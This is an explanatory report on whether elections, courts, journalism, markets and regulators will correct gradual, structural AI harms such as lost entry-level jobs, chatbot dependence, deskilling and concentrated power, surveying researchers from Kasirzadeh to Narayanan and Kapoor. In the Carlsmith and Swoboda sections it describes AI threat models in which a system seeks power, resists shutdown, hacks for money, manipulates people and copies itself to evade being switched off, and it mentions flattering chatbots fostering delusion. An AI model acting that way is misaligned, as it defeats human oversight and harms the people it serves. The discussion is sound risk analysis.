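# Will Democracies and Markets Correct Gradual AI Harms?

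## What does it mean to say that gradual AI harms will be corrected?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish harms that arrive suddenly from harms that build up over years. A sudden harm might be a cyberattack that blacks out a continent, or a very capable AI system that escapes the control of the company that built it. Slow harms come from ordinary use, as the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude spread through offices, schools, homes and governments. Many people think slow harms are less dangerous because, over those years, people will notice them and reverse them through elections, courts, journalism, markets and regulation before they become catastrophic. This report calls that reasoning the correction argument.

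### Gradual harms and structural harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes, a contrast that several later authors took up. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources, including people, to make more of them. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until some trigger brings it down. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. In her own scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids across three continents starts the collapse after years of manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and lost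 trust.

Other accounts do not involve a triggering event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them bit by bit, and that nothing in the process has to look like an attack or a crash. Both accounts describe a slow build-up. A gradual harm, in this sense, is damage that accumulates over years through many small changes, with no single event that marks it.

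Four harms of this kind come up often. Companies give AI the routine work they used to give beginners, so young people find it harder to get a first job. Lonely people turn to chatbots for comfort because chatbots are always available, and some come to depend on them and let their friendships lapse. Professionals who leave the hard part of a job to AI get out of practice, and their successors may never learn to do it unaided. The few companies and governments that control the most capable systems gain wealth and influence, which they can use to gain more.

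The harms in these examples are structural. They come from the ways many people and organisations use a technology under their incentives, and they can occur even when nobody breaks the law and the software works as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they thought analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents and missed everything else. They illustrate it with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that European governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring on the First World War, even though the trains ran as designed.

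Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the cases by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. Stopping the bomb-maker or making the engineer more careful would reduce the risk a good deal. With a structural harm, the risk would stay about the same, because the next firm or government faces the same pressures. They compare structural harm to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

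Real cases mix the types. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, early commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. They also found that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, so competition was largely responsible for what had looked like a malfunction.

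"Gradual" describes the pace of a harm and "structural" describes its cause, so a harm can be one without the other. If the railway explanation is right, the First World War was structural and abrupt. A government that spends ten years using AI to wear down its opponents does gradual harm on purpose. The four examples above are both gradual and structural, which makes them harder to correct because the damage has no clear date and arresting a culprit would not end it.

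### How correction is supposed to work

In corrective feedback, which engineers call negative feedback, the growth of a harm sets off actions that reduce it. A thermostat works this way, turning the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it is warm again. In reinforcing feedback, which engineers call positive feedback, the growth of a harm makes further growth easier. The concentration of power is the clearest of the four examples, because wealth buys political influence and political influence protects wealth.

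The systems scientist Donella Meadows (1992) argued in a column that markets and democracy work as well as they do because they rely on feedback. Sellers who charge too much lose customers, and politicians who thwart the public lose votes. She added that both work badly when information reaches people late or distorted, "sometimes inevitably, often deliberately". The argument that gradual AI harms will be corrected relies on this feedback and has to account for delay and distortion. Its premises are as follows.

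1. While a gradual AI harm is building up, people can measure it, trace it to AI and recognise it as a harm (the visibility assumption).
2. The people who see the harm can move someone who has both the motive and the power to reduce it (the response assumption).
3. The remedy takes effect before the harm becomes very hard to undo (the time assumption).
4. AI does not itself weaken the institutions that are supposed to do the correcting (the independence assumption).
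5. Therefore people will notice gradual AI harms and reverse them before they become catastrophic.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, as the thermostat example shows. If its thermometer sticks at 20 degrees, the heating never comes on and the room goes cold. If the thermometer works but isn't connected to the boiler, the heating still doesn't come on. Meadows describes a failure of timing at Dartmouth College, where occupants could change a thermostat only by phoning the maintenance office and waiting hours for a technician. The temperature swung back and forth and was seldom comfortable. And if the room gets cold enough to freeze the pipes, the heating can no longer warm it.

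Meadows also tells a story about visibility in a Dutch housing development. The houses were identical except that some had the electricity meter in the front hall and others in the basement. Households with the meter in the hall used thirty percent less electricity. She gives no source for the figure, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

The argument needs all four premises to hold for every harm that could become catastrophic. Catching three such harms would not protect a society from a fourth that it missed. The other three premises also depend on the independence assumption, because people learn about harms partly from journalists and act on them partly through courts and elections. If AI weakened those institutions, the first three premises would be less likely to hold.

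The time assumption depends on lock-in, a state that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that lock-in often has little to do with one technology being better than another. It can come from money already spent, routines, the need to match what everyone else does, or a small event at the right moment. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with an act of parliament in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War did much to settle the same question in the United States. Neither track width caused a catastrophe. Lock-in is dangerous only when people cannot leave a very bad state.

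With AI, a series of sensible decisions may lead to such a state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity losing control over its future through an accumulation of local, often rational, delegations that could in extreme cases become irreversible. Suppose an insurance company has good reasons to let software decide claims. In the first year, it can easily go back to its human assessors. Ten years later, the assessors have retired and neither the company nor its competitors have trained new ones, so there is nobody to hire.

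The two sides disagree about whether such a drift would meet resistance. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only reinforcing feedback, and depict societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technological upheavals did provoke opposition, such as the machine-breaking of the Luddites in England in 1811 and 1812. The objection is partly right, because both papers say little about organised resistance. But both accept that corrective feedback exists, and doubt that it will stay strong enough. Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length the mechanisms that now keep economies and governments responsive to people, and argue that AI would weaken them. Kasirzadeh holds that a society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions pile up. Jedlička does not promise that resistance will succeed. He expects futures that branch, reverse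 or jump, with serious social conflict along the way.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who say that society will correct AI's gradual harms may mean that people will eventually reduce them (the weak conclusion), or that none of them will end in a permanent, civilisation-wide loss (the strong conclusion). The fifth line of the argument above amounts to the strong conclusion, but much of the everyday confidence behind it rests on the weak one, which people believe because they have fixed bad situations before.

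An invented case shows how one conclusion can be true without the other. Suppose that over fifteen years AI takes over most office work in some country. Unemployment rises, voters are furious, and a new government taxes the AI companies and pays every adult a comfortable income. Regulators ban the chatbot features that foster dependence. Hospitals make their doctors practise without AI one day a week. People are richer than before and, by most surveys, happier. They noticed the harms and reduced them, so the weak conclusion is true.

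Meanwhile the government has come to depend on taxes from a handful of companies. Strikes have no effect, because nobody needs the strikers' labor. Ministers sign laws that AI systems have drafted and that no official can check. When citizens later want to change course, they cannot, and never will be able to. If every country goes the same way, the strong conclusion is false. The successful reforms may even have helped hide the problem, since comfortable people have less reason to ask who is in charge.

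Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version of this "relative disempowerment". People keep their absolute wealth, and may become richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. They see a partial cultural parallel in the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than their predecessors had, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

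*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three outcomes that would count as a permanent, civilisation-wide loss: human extinction, a collapse after which the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, and a future in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. Of the three, gradual harms could most plausibly lead to the last without anyone seeing a disaster.

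Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain why every realistic way of regaining it would close and stay closed. Heavy reliance on AI is not enough evidence, because people delegate decisions all the time and keep the ability to take them back. Failing to regain control by a particular date is not enough either. The invented country does not meet this standard, because the story stipulates that citizens "never will" regain control. It shows that the two conclusions are logically separate, but not how likely the bad combination is.

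The strong conclusion could also be true and the weak one false. Doctors might lose a diagnostic skill and never regain it, and beginners might struggle to find work for generations, without civilisation losing its future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI is a normal technology whose effects will unfold at the pace of human and institutional change, worry about something close to this. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list job losses, inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks of AI, and judge such risks "unlikely to be existential" but "extremely serious". A person can therefore accept the strong conclusion because they think the harms won't be existential, without any confidence that voters and markets will correct them.

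### What depends on the answer

People use the correction argument to decide what to work on now. If it holds, slow AI harms need less work in advance than sudden ones. Tom Davidson makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he offers as rough notes. He argues that preparing for an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is urgent because, by the time either became apparent, it might be too late to respond, and powerful opponents would be fighting the response. A gradual loss of influence would be visible as it happened. People would understand it better over time, could use more capable AI to help them deal with it, and in the most extreme case would all have a very strong incentive to stop it. Davidson concludes that this "suggests punting work on this", meaning leaving it for later. Kasirzadeh, who doubts that corrective feedback will hold, wants equal attention for slow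 pathways and monitoring bodies that watch for harms adding up across different parts of society.

Davidson's advice depends on the strong conclusion. If people will eventually reduce most of the harms but one may become permanent first, that harm needs early work just as a sudden catastrophe does, and nobody knows beforehand which harm it will be. Even the strong conclusion supports a claim only about permanent loss, since people can still be harmed before a correction comes. For example, a graduate who cannot find a first job this year gains little from a law that passes in ten years.

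## Who makes this argument, and how far does each version go?

Writers who defend something like the correction argument attach conditions that the everyday version leaves out. Some were also thinking of sudden dangers, such as an AI system trying to seize power, and their reasoning changes when applied to slow harms.

### The normal-technology view

The most developed defence comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed societies. They separate three steps that people often conflate in public debate. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies then turn the method into products. Finally, people and organisations change how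 they work to use the products. Narayanan and Kapoor call this last step diffusion and expect it to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI does good or damage when somebody deploys it. Many decisions lie between a new model and any effect on the public, and they give people "many points of leverage". Suppose a company trains a model that reads medical scans. It does not affect patients until a regulator approves it, a hospital buys it and doctors decide how far to rely on it, and any of them can refuse or set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices already restrain careless use by doctors. They think people can worry less about how fast AI systems improve because such limits lie outside the systems.

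Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their example of the leverage working. Waymo, which by their account has a strong safety culture, has the best safety record. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped cause success here, though they compare only four companies, and the outcome for the fourth, Tesla, was still unknown when they wrote. They also note that firms in older industries, such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, competed by cutting corners on safety. The market did not stop this race because customers could not judge how safe a product was. It ended when regulators made firms bear the cost of their bad practices.

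Social media is their example of the leverage failing. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces arguably did not align the companies' revenues with the public good, and that regulators were slow to act. They explain the contrast with cars mainly by how easily harm can be attributed. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the damage to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to people.

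They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Most of the slow harms that worry people, such as dependence on chatbots or the loss of professional skills, are more like social media. A school or a health service could still refuse to buy a product, but its managers would find it hard to know whether they should.

The slow dangers Narayanan and Kapoor list include inequality, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these dangers matter far more than rogue AI, because they come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests with a more powerful tool. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor say their own concern "is simply about the current path of capitalism".

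Narayanan and Kapoor say in a single sentence that such dangers are unlikely to be existential. They do not argue that voters or regulators would stop the harms in time, so they offer only an opinion in support of the strong conclusion. Damage to the press and to democracy would also violate the independence assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem, and they want governments to redouble their efforts to protect the free press and the other foundations of democracy.

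In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their expectation that people can keep AI under control depends partly on people working to control it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the main part of that work resilience, which means building up a society's capacity to absorb harm, limit the damage and adapt. In the original essay they recommended it mostly against potential catastrophes, and in the guide they concede that they should have been clearer about its role in "more diffuse risks". They favor it partly because AI's social effects are hard to foresee. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which people become delusional during long exchanges with a flattering chatbot. The wave of AI election manipulation that many people predicted did not arrive. They conclude that institutions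 will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw, and admit that this makes AI a more serious challenge for policymakers.

It is hard for institutions to be nimble. The guide itself gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the problems caused by failing to modernise have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to illustrate how slowly institutions take up useful technology, but it also shows that people can agree a problem exists and still leave it in place for decades.

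By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were more openly worried about government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say governments have not invested in resilience, despite its usefulness, because "we are not great at normal policymaking". Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many smaller bodies to act together, and they think decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have left the United States bad at this. Transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers have support on both sides of the AI debate, yet Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on them. The essay deals with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, which frightens people. Slow harms would require the same institutions to act with less public alarm to push them.

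In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) distinguish their view from those of two groups. One expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to overcome social obstacles. The other treats existing professions, rules and organisations as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions "an important source of stability", but say they need "serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

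Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their attitude to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the 2025 guide, they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if it happened. The first question on the new organisation's research agenda is how to measure progress towards it.

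Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to reassurance in a slide from a World Bank conference talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*. On how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks, Narayanan answered, "We have work to do but we're on track." That answer doesn't cover inequality or democratic backsliding, which the original essay classes separately as serious but non-catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people will have many opportunities to correct AI's harms, but not that correction is automatic. They want reform to start now, whereas Davidson would leave slow harms for later.

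Weyl, Evans and White read history more hopefully but reach a similar position in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. They compare AI with the industrialisation that concentrated wealth in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Journalists such as Ida Tarbell exposed corporate abuses, social scientists connected their research to government, and politicians such as Robert La Follette turned the pressure into law. The country got antitrust enforcement, independent regulatory agencies and a professional civil service. On their account, Americans corrected the harms by building new institutions, because those of a farming republic could not restrain the new corporations. Weyl and his co-authors, two of whom work at Microsoft, attribute the AI harms they foresee to "institutional neglect". They think that avoiding these harms will take investment on a scale comparable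 to what industrialisation required. Anyone who accepts their history has reason to believe that correction is possible, but also to doubt that today's elections, courts and regulators can manage it as they stand.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version iterative deployment. It releases gradually more capable systems so that the company and everyone else can learn from each one before the next arrives. Before adopting this policy, OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It later decided this worry was misplaced.

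In 2023 OpenAI set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than people. It argued that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one, because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. People could also work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The company hoped to learn through a "tight feedback loop" so that humanity would have more than one chance to get AGI right. It promised to change its plans significantly if the downsides of releasing models, including social and economic disruption, came to outweigh the benefits. It also said the final stages might go quickly even if the transition began slowly.

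OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning in more detail. If AGI arrives as a series of systems, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The only sensible preparation for a single jump to AGI would be to treat today's systems with great caution, as practice. OpenAI lists three kinds of failure: deliberate misuse, misaligned AI (systems that act against human values or intentions), and societal disruption, such as rising inequality or shifts in social norms. It concedes that some disruption may be unavoidable and leaves the trade-offs to be decided democratically.

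The company is more specific about what it would do if a model became too risky. It might keep the model in secure test settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools developed with it. These steps can keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, but they would do much less about harm that comes from millions of ordinary customers using a product that works well.

OpenAI's chief executive set out the company's current principles in April 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment and says that society has to contend with each new level of capability in turn, which "requires time". He also commits the company to "avoiding potential corrosive societal effects" and to caution while the effects are uncertain, and he expects periods when it will need to work with governments on serious societal problems before going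 further. He promises that "we will learn quickly and course-correct". However, his two examples of resilience, defences against engineered pathogens and against cyberattacks, both concern sudden dangers, and he does not explain how the company would recognise a corrosive effect.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. It earns money when people use its products, and it wrote in 2023 that it wanted to promote wider use because it expected this to do good. Altman acknowledges that the company buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. A company in that position benefits from the theory that releasing products makes the world safer. The theory could still be right, and people plausibly do learn more from a gradual release than from a sudden one. The commercial interest matters most when the evidence from a release suggests holding back, because OpenAI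 would lose money by doing so and also has a large say in how to interpret that evidence.

Even an impartial company would have trouble using iterative deployment on slow harms. AI companies often replace a model within months, while a shortage of experienced accountants might take ten years to appear. By then the company would have released many more models, and nobody could easily tell which had contributed. Iterative deployment should work much better for problems that show up within weeks, such as scams or offensive answers.

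### Corrective feedback loops

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discussed correction in a 2022 analysis of AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Such a system might acquire money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal. Carlsmith does not assume that the first such failure would end in disaster. Incidents would give developers a reason to fix their systems, customers a reason to stop using them and governments a reason to intervene. He sees these corrective feedback loops as a source of hope but not a guarantee, because the trouble could escalate too quickly for people to respond.

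Slow harms mostly avoid the problem of rapid escalation, which favors Carlsmith's reasoning, but they also tend to lack the incidents that start the feedback. When an AI system steals money or resists a shutdown, its developers know something has gone wrong because nobody wanted it to behave that way. When a law firm uses AI for work it once gave to trainees, the software does what the firm paid for. The developer has no fault to fix, and the firm has no reason to cancel its subscription because it is saving money. Correction then depends on some other signal, such as employment statistics that show fewer young people starting careers, and on somebody being willing to act on it.

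Carlsmith is also concerned with correcting a different problem, AI systems that work against people. Almost everyone would want to stop such a system once they knew about it, but a slow harm usually has beneficiaries, who will probably argue that it is not a harm.

### Checkpoints for intervention

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, answered a question about AI causing human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He added that people would then turn the computers off. He has since come to worry about AI, mainly because of malicious use.

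In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues develop the idea in more detail. They argue that AI depends on people for its energy, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent AI would have reason to preserve humanity unless machines could do everything from mining metals to building power plants. They expect the move to such an economy to take a long time, and call each major step "a natural checkpoint for human intervention". They also count government decisions on whether to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction as checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they argue, people would learn that a hypothetical danger had become more credible. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

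Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), who are philosophers and other scholars, later turned such remarks into a formal argument to test it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the economy fully, and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their ability to shut it down.
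3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent such an AI from destroying humanity.

Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints would fail because they come after the superintelligence exists. It could get money or weapons by hacking, manipulate people into helping it, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They see more promise in the decision whether to build it. Stopping there would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and every developer to hold back, and they doubt that either would happen. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading laboratory joined.

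Their main objection to the optimists is much weaker when harms are slow, because no hostile intelligence is hiding its plans or copying itself, and the people involved can in principle change their minds at any time.

Richards and colleagues imagine major steps that people would notice, but slow harms may not have such distinct checkpoints. Firms can also automate an economy through millions of purchases, each too small to attract attention, without anyone deciding in favour of full automation or being responsible for refusing it. A government could create a checkpoint, for example by requiring approval once AI handles a certain share of the country's insurance claims, but officials would have to choose the threshold in advance and firms would have to report the figures.

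The two difficulties that Swoboda and colleagues find at the early checkpoint also remain. People have to recognise the danger and cooperate to avoid it, and a firm that refuses to automate may lose business to one that does. Delay adds another difficulty, because reversing ten years of automation would take away services people have come to rely on, whereas refusing to build a weapon only gives up something nobody has yet.

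The checkpoints also guard against a different outcome from gradual disempowerment. Swoboda and colleagues define existential risk mainly as the risk of human extinction, and Richards and colleagues treat a breakdown of the social fabric or democracy as something that may not be existential, though "certainly bad enough". A fully automated economy would be an early warning for people who worry about extinction. But it could be most of the disaster for people who worry about gradual disempowerment, since workers would already have lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed. The argument that people will notice full automation in time to prevent extinction may therefore be sound and still do little to reassure them.

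The table compares the versions by what each expects people to correct and what has to go right.

| Author | What gets corrected | By whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Harms from the use of AI, including inequality and concentration of power | Users, firms, professions, regulators and lawmakers | Institutions reform and governments invest in resilience |
| Weyl and colleagues | Harms that follow when institutions lag behind AI | New and redesigned institutions | Societies invest heavily and deliberately in building them |
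| OpenAI | Misuse, faulty models and, in principle, social disruption | The company, governments and the public | Progress stays gradual and the company holds back when the evidence is bad |
| Carlsmith | Unintended power-seeking by AI systems | Developers, customers and governments | Incidents come early and do not escalate too fast |
| Richards and colleagues | Developments that could let a rogue AI cause extinction | Researchers, governments and the people who supply AI with resources | People recognise the checkpoints and agree to act at them |

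## How are elections, courts, journalism, markets and regulators supposed to correct a harm?

People trusted free societies to correct their own mistakes long before anyone worried about AI. The theorists who best justified this trust also described the conditions it depends on, and some harms meet those conditions much better than others.

### Why free societies should be able to repair mistakes

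Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, thought that Americans wrote clumsy laws and often elected mediocre officials. He concluded in *Democracy in America* that the country prospered anyway mainly because Americans could repair their mistakes. Officials held power for short periods. Corrupt officials had no lasting common cause with the others, and their rivals' ambition helped to expose them. No ruling class had interests permanently opposed to the majority's, so once voters recognised a mistake, little prevented them from correcting it.

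Tocqueville did not expect voters to recognise a harm quickly. A man in Philadelphia told him that cheap spirits caused almost all the crime in America, but that any legislator who voted to tax them would lose his seat. American statesmen answered such complaints by saying that experience would teach the people their true interests. Tocqueville thought this was often true, but warned that "many nations may forfeit their existence" while waiting to learn from their errors. His praise for democracy's ability to correct its mistakes applied to a country that could survive bad laws long enough to change them, and the United States of his day had no powerful neighbours to punish its mistakes.

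The philosopher Karl Popper valued democracy mainly as a way to correct mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. On his account, a country is a democracy if its people can dismiss the government without bloodshed. He wanted reformers to tackle the worst present evils one institution at a time, because a small reform that goes wrong does limited damage and people have a fair chance of working out why it failed.

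Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought that sensible officials already worked this way. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he observed that nobody can calculate all the effects of a large policy. Administrators therefore compare a few options close to what they already do, try one and adjust, so their mistakes stay small and fairly quick to undo. Lindblom also expected most interests to have a watchdog, an agency or pressure group that would protest when others neglected them.

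Making policy in small steps protects a society against large policy mistakes, but it works less well against gradual harms because they also build up in small steps. For example, a law firm that hands its trainees' work to AI bit by bit has no reason to add up what all the other firms are doing.

Somebody therefore has to notice the total. The American philosopher John Dewey (1927) built a theory of government on this step in *The public and its problems*. He calls a transaction private if it affects only the people who take part in it. If it has lasting and serious effects on others, those others share an interest in controlling it, and he calls them a public. His example is the blood feud. An injury at first concerned the victim and the attacker, but their relatives joined in and the quarrel could last for generations. When people recognised what feuds did to whole families, they set up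 procedures for settling them and appointed officials to run the procedures.

Dewey thought that industrial society had made this recognition much harder. During the First World War, American politicians urged farmers to grow more, prices rose, and farmers took on mortgages to expand. After the war, impoverished countries stopped buying, leaving the farmers in debt. The farmers could hardly have predicted this, because the causes lay in the finances of countries most of them had never seen. Dewey described such consequences as "felt rather than perceived", meaning that people suffer them without being able to trace their causes.

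Even after people recognise themselves as a public, they may struggle to act, because they inherit agencies designed for earlier problems and have to use them to create new ones. Dewey was responding to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought policy issues were so far from ordinary life that mass opinion would always be ill-informed and easy to manipulate. Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but believed that better communication and stronger communities could overcome these problems.

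In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that nineteenth-century governments extended markets to land, labour and money, and that the people this hurt demanded protection and got factory laws, trade unions, tariffs and central banks. He called the spread of markets and the reaction against it a double movement, and thought the reaction arose without any central plan. The reaction was not always benign in his view, since he counted fascism among the responses to the collapse of the market order in the 1930s.

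Polanyi also argued that the rate of a change often matters as much as its direction. Tudor and early Stuart kings tried to stop English landowners from enclosing common land for sheep, and later historians mocked them for failing. Polanyi replied that the kings had slowed the enclosures, which gave displaced people more time to find other work. By the same reasoning, a law that delayed the automation of office work by ten years could do a lot of good even if all of that work were eventually automated.

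### Five channels and one harm

Modern societies have five regular ways of turning a complaint into a remedy. The table sets out what each requires.

| Channel | What has to become known | Who must act | Why they would act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters connect the harm with what politicians did or failed to do | Politicians | They want to win the next election | Pass laws, spend money, create agencies |
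| Courts | A particular defendant injured a particular person | The injured person, lawyers and judges | Compensation, fees and professional duty | Award damages, order a practice to stop, make firms hand over documents |
| Journalism | Something newsworthy that a reporter can document | Reporters, editors and their informants | Readers, prestige and a sense of duty | Publish, with no power to compel anyone |
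| Markets | Customers find the product worse than the alternatives | Customers, the seller and its rivals | Customers want better value and firms want their money | Leave, complain, redesign the product or sell a better one |
| Regulators | The harm is real and falls within an agency's legal powers | Officials | Legal duty, reputation and pressure from legislators | Demand data, set rules, fine firms, ban products |

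Suppose several million lonely people come to rely on a companion chatbot and, over five years, see less and less of their friends. Most of them like the product.

The company would hear from its customers first. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a firm or organisation that lets them down by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). He thought exit corrects a firm best when some customers leave and others stay, because the departures alert the managers and the remaining customers fund the improvements. He also saw that exit can weaken voice, and suggested that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the shippers who would have fought hardest for better trains could switch to trucks.

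Something similar could happen with the chatbot. People who dislike what it does to them would stop using it early, before they depended on it. Those who remained would be the least able to leave and the most likely to protest if the company made the chatbot less absorbing. Managers would see long conversations and loyal subscribers, which in most businesses are signs of a good product. The friends whom users no longer call would lose something too, but they aren't customers, so they couldn't cancel. A rival could sell a companion that encouraged people to go out, but it would have to persuade customers to pay for a product they would use less.

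A journalist could reach people outside the market. She might find a former employee with internal research on dependence, or tell the story of one user whose life fell apart. A suicide would attract far more coverage than millions of people going out a little less, so readers might learn about the rarest form of the harm and little about the most common. Her story also corrects the harm only if someone with the power to change the product reads it and responds.

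Courts can help correct a harm, but they need an individual case. A family suing a chatbot company over a death would have an injury, a date and a defendant, though it would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death and that the person's earlier loneliness was not the whole cause. If the case went ahead, the judge could order the company to hand over its documents, and damages might persuade it to change the design for everyone. Someone who has only drifted away from her friends would have trouble finding a lawyer, because the law offers no obvious compensation for that.

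A regulator could act without waiting for a plaintiff. It could collect data from every company, pay for studies that compare users of companion chatbots with similar people who don't use them, and ban the features that do most to keep people talking. But a companion chatbot is not clearly a medicine, a toy or a broadcast, so the agencies responsible for each might all decide that another agency should regulate it. Officials also have weak incentives to act, because they gain little by moving early against a popular product and may rely on the industry for technical advice.

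Elected politicians could give regulators the powers they lack, fund youth clubs, or give families a clearer right to sue. For that to happen, voters would have to care enough about dependence on AI companions for it to compete with taxes, housing and immigration, and voters tend to reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for prevention. Many voters would also be fond of their companions and might oppose restrictions on them, just as the legislators Tocqueville heard about in Philadelphia feared opposition from their own voters.

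The channels can help one another. A lawsuit might bring out documents that a journalist publishes, and the story might give a politician the support she needs to pass a law. So a correction could begin in any of them, and a society with five channels is safer than one that relies on a single regulator. But all five depend on somebody connecting the loneliness with the product. If nobody has measured that connection, judges, voters and regulators all lack the same evidence.

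### Evidence from India and Brazil

Economists have tested parts of this account, and the results are encouraging for harms that people can easily see. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) studies how India's state governments responded to poor harvests and floods. In its theory, voters cannot directly observe how hard a politician works for them. Some politicians would help the needy anyway and some never would, but many will help if it improves their chances of re-election. Newspapers give this last group a reason to help by reporting their efforts to voters.

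A study of India's sixteen main states from 1958 to 1992 allowed for fixed differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. It found that a 1 percent rise in newspaper circulation was associated with a 2.4 percent rise in the food a state distributed to the public and a 5.5 percent rise in its spending on disaster relief. A state's income made no detectable difference to either.

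States with higher newspaper circulation also responded more strongly when food production fell. After a 10 percent fall, a state with median circulation distributed about 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 percent more. Responses were also stronger in states with high turnout at the previous election and close competition between parties. States distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years before them, which suggests that politicians knew when voters were paying attention.

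Besley and Burgess have a good reply to the objection that newspaper circulation might simply indicate a better-educated or better-organised state. The whole effect came from papers in regional languages, which are more likely to cover local events and which poor people are more likely to be able to read. Papers in English and Hindi had no detectable effect, although they should have shown one too if circulation merely reflected education. The study still cannot rule out every other explanation, since nobody assigned newspapers to states at random.

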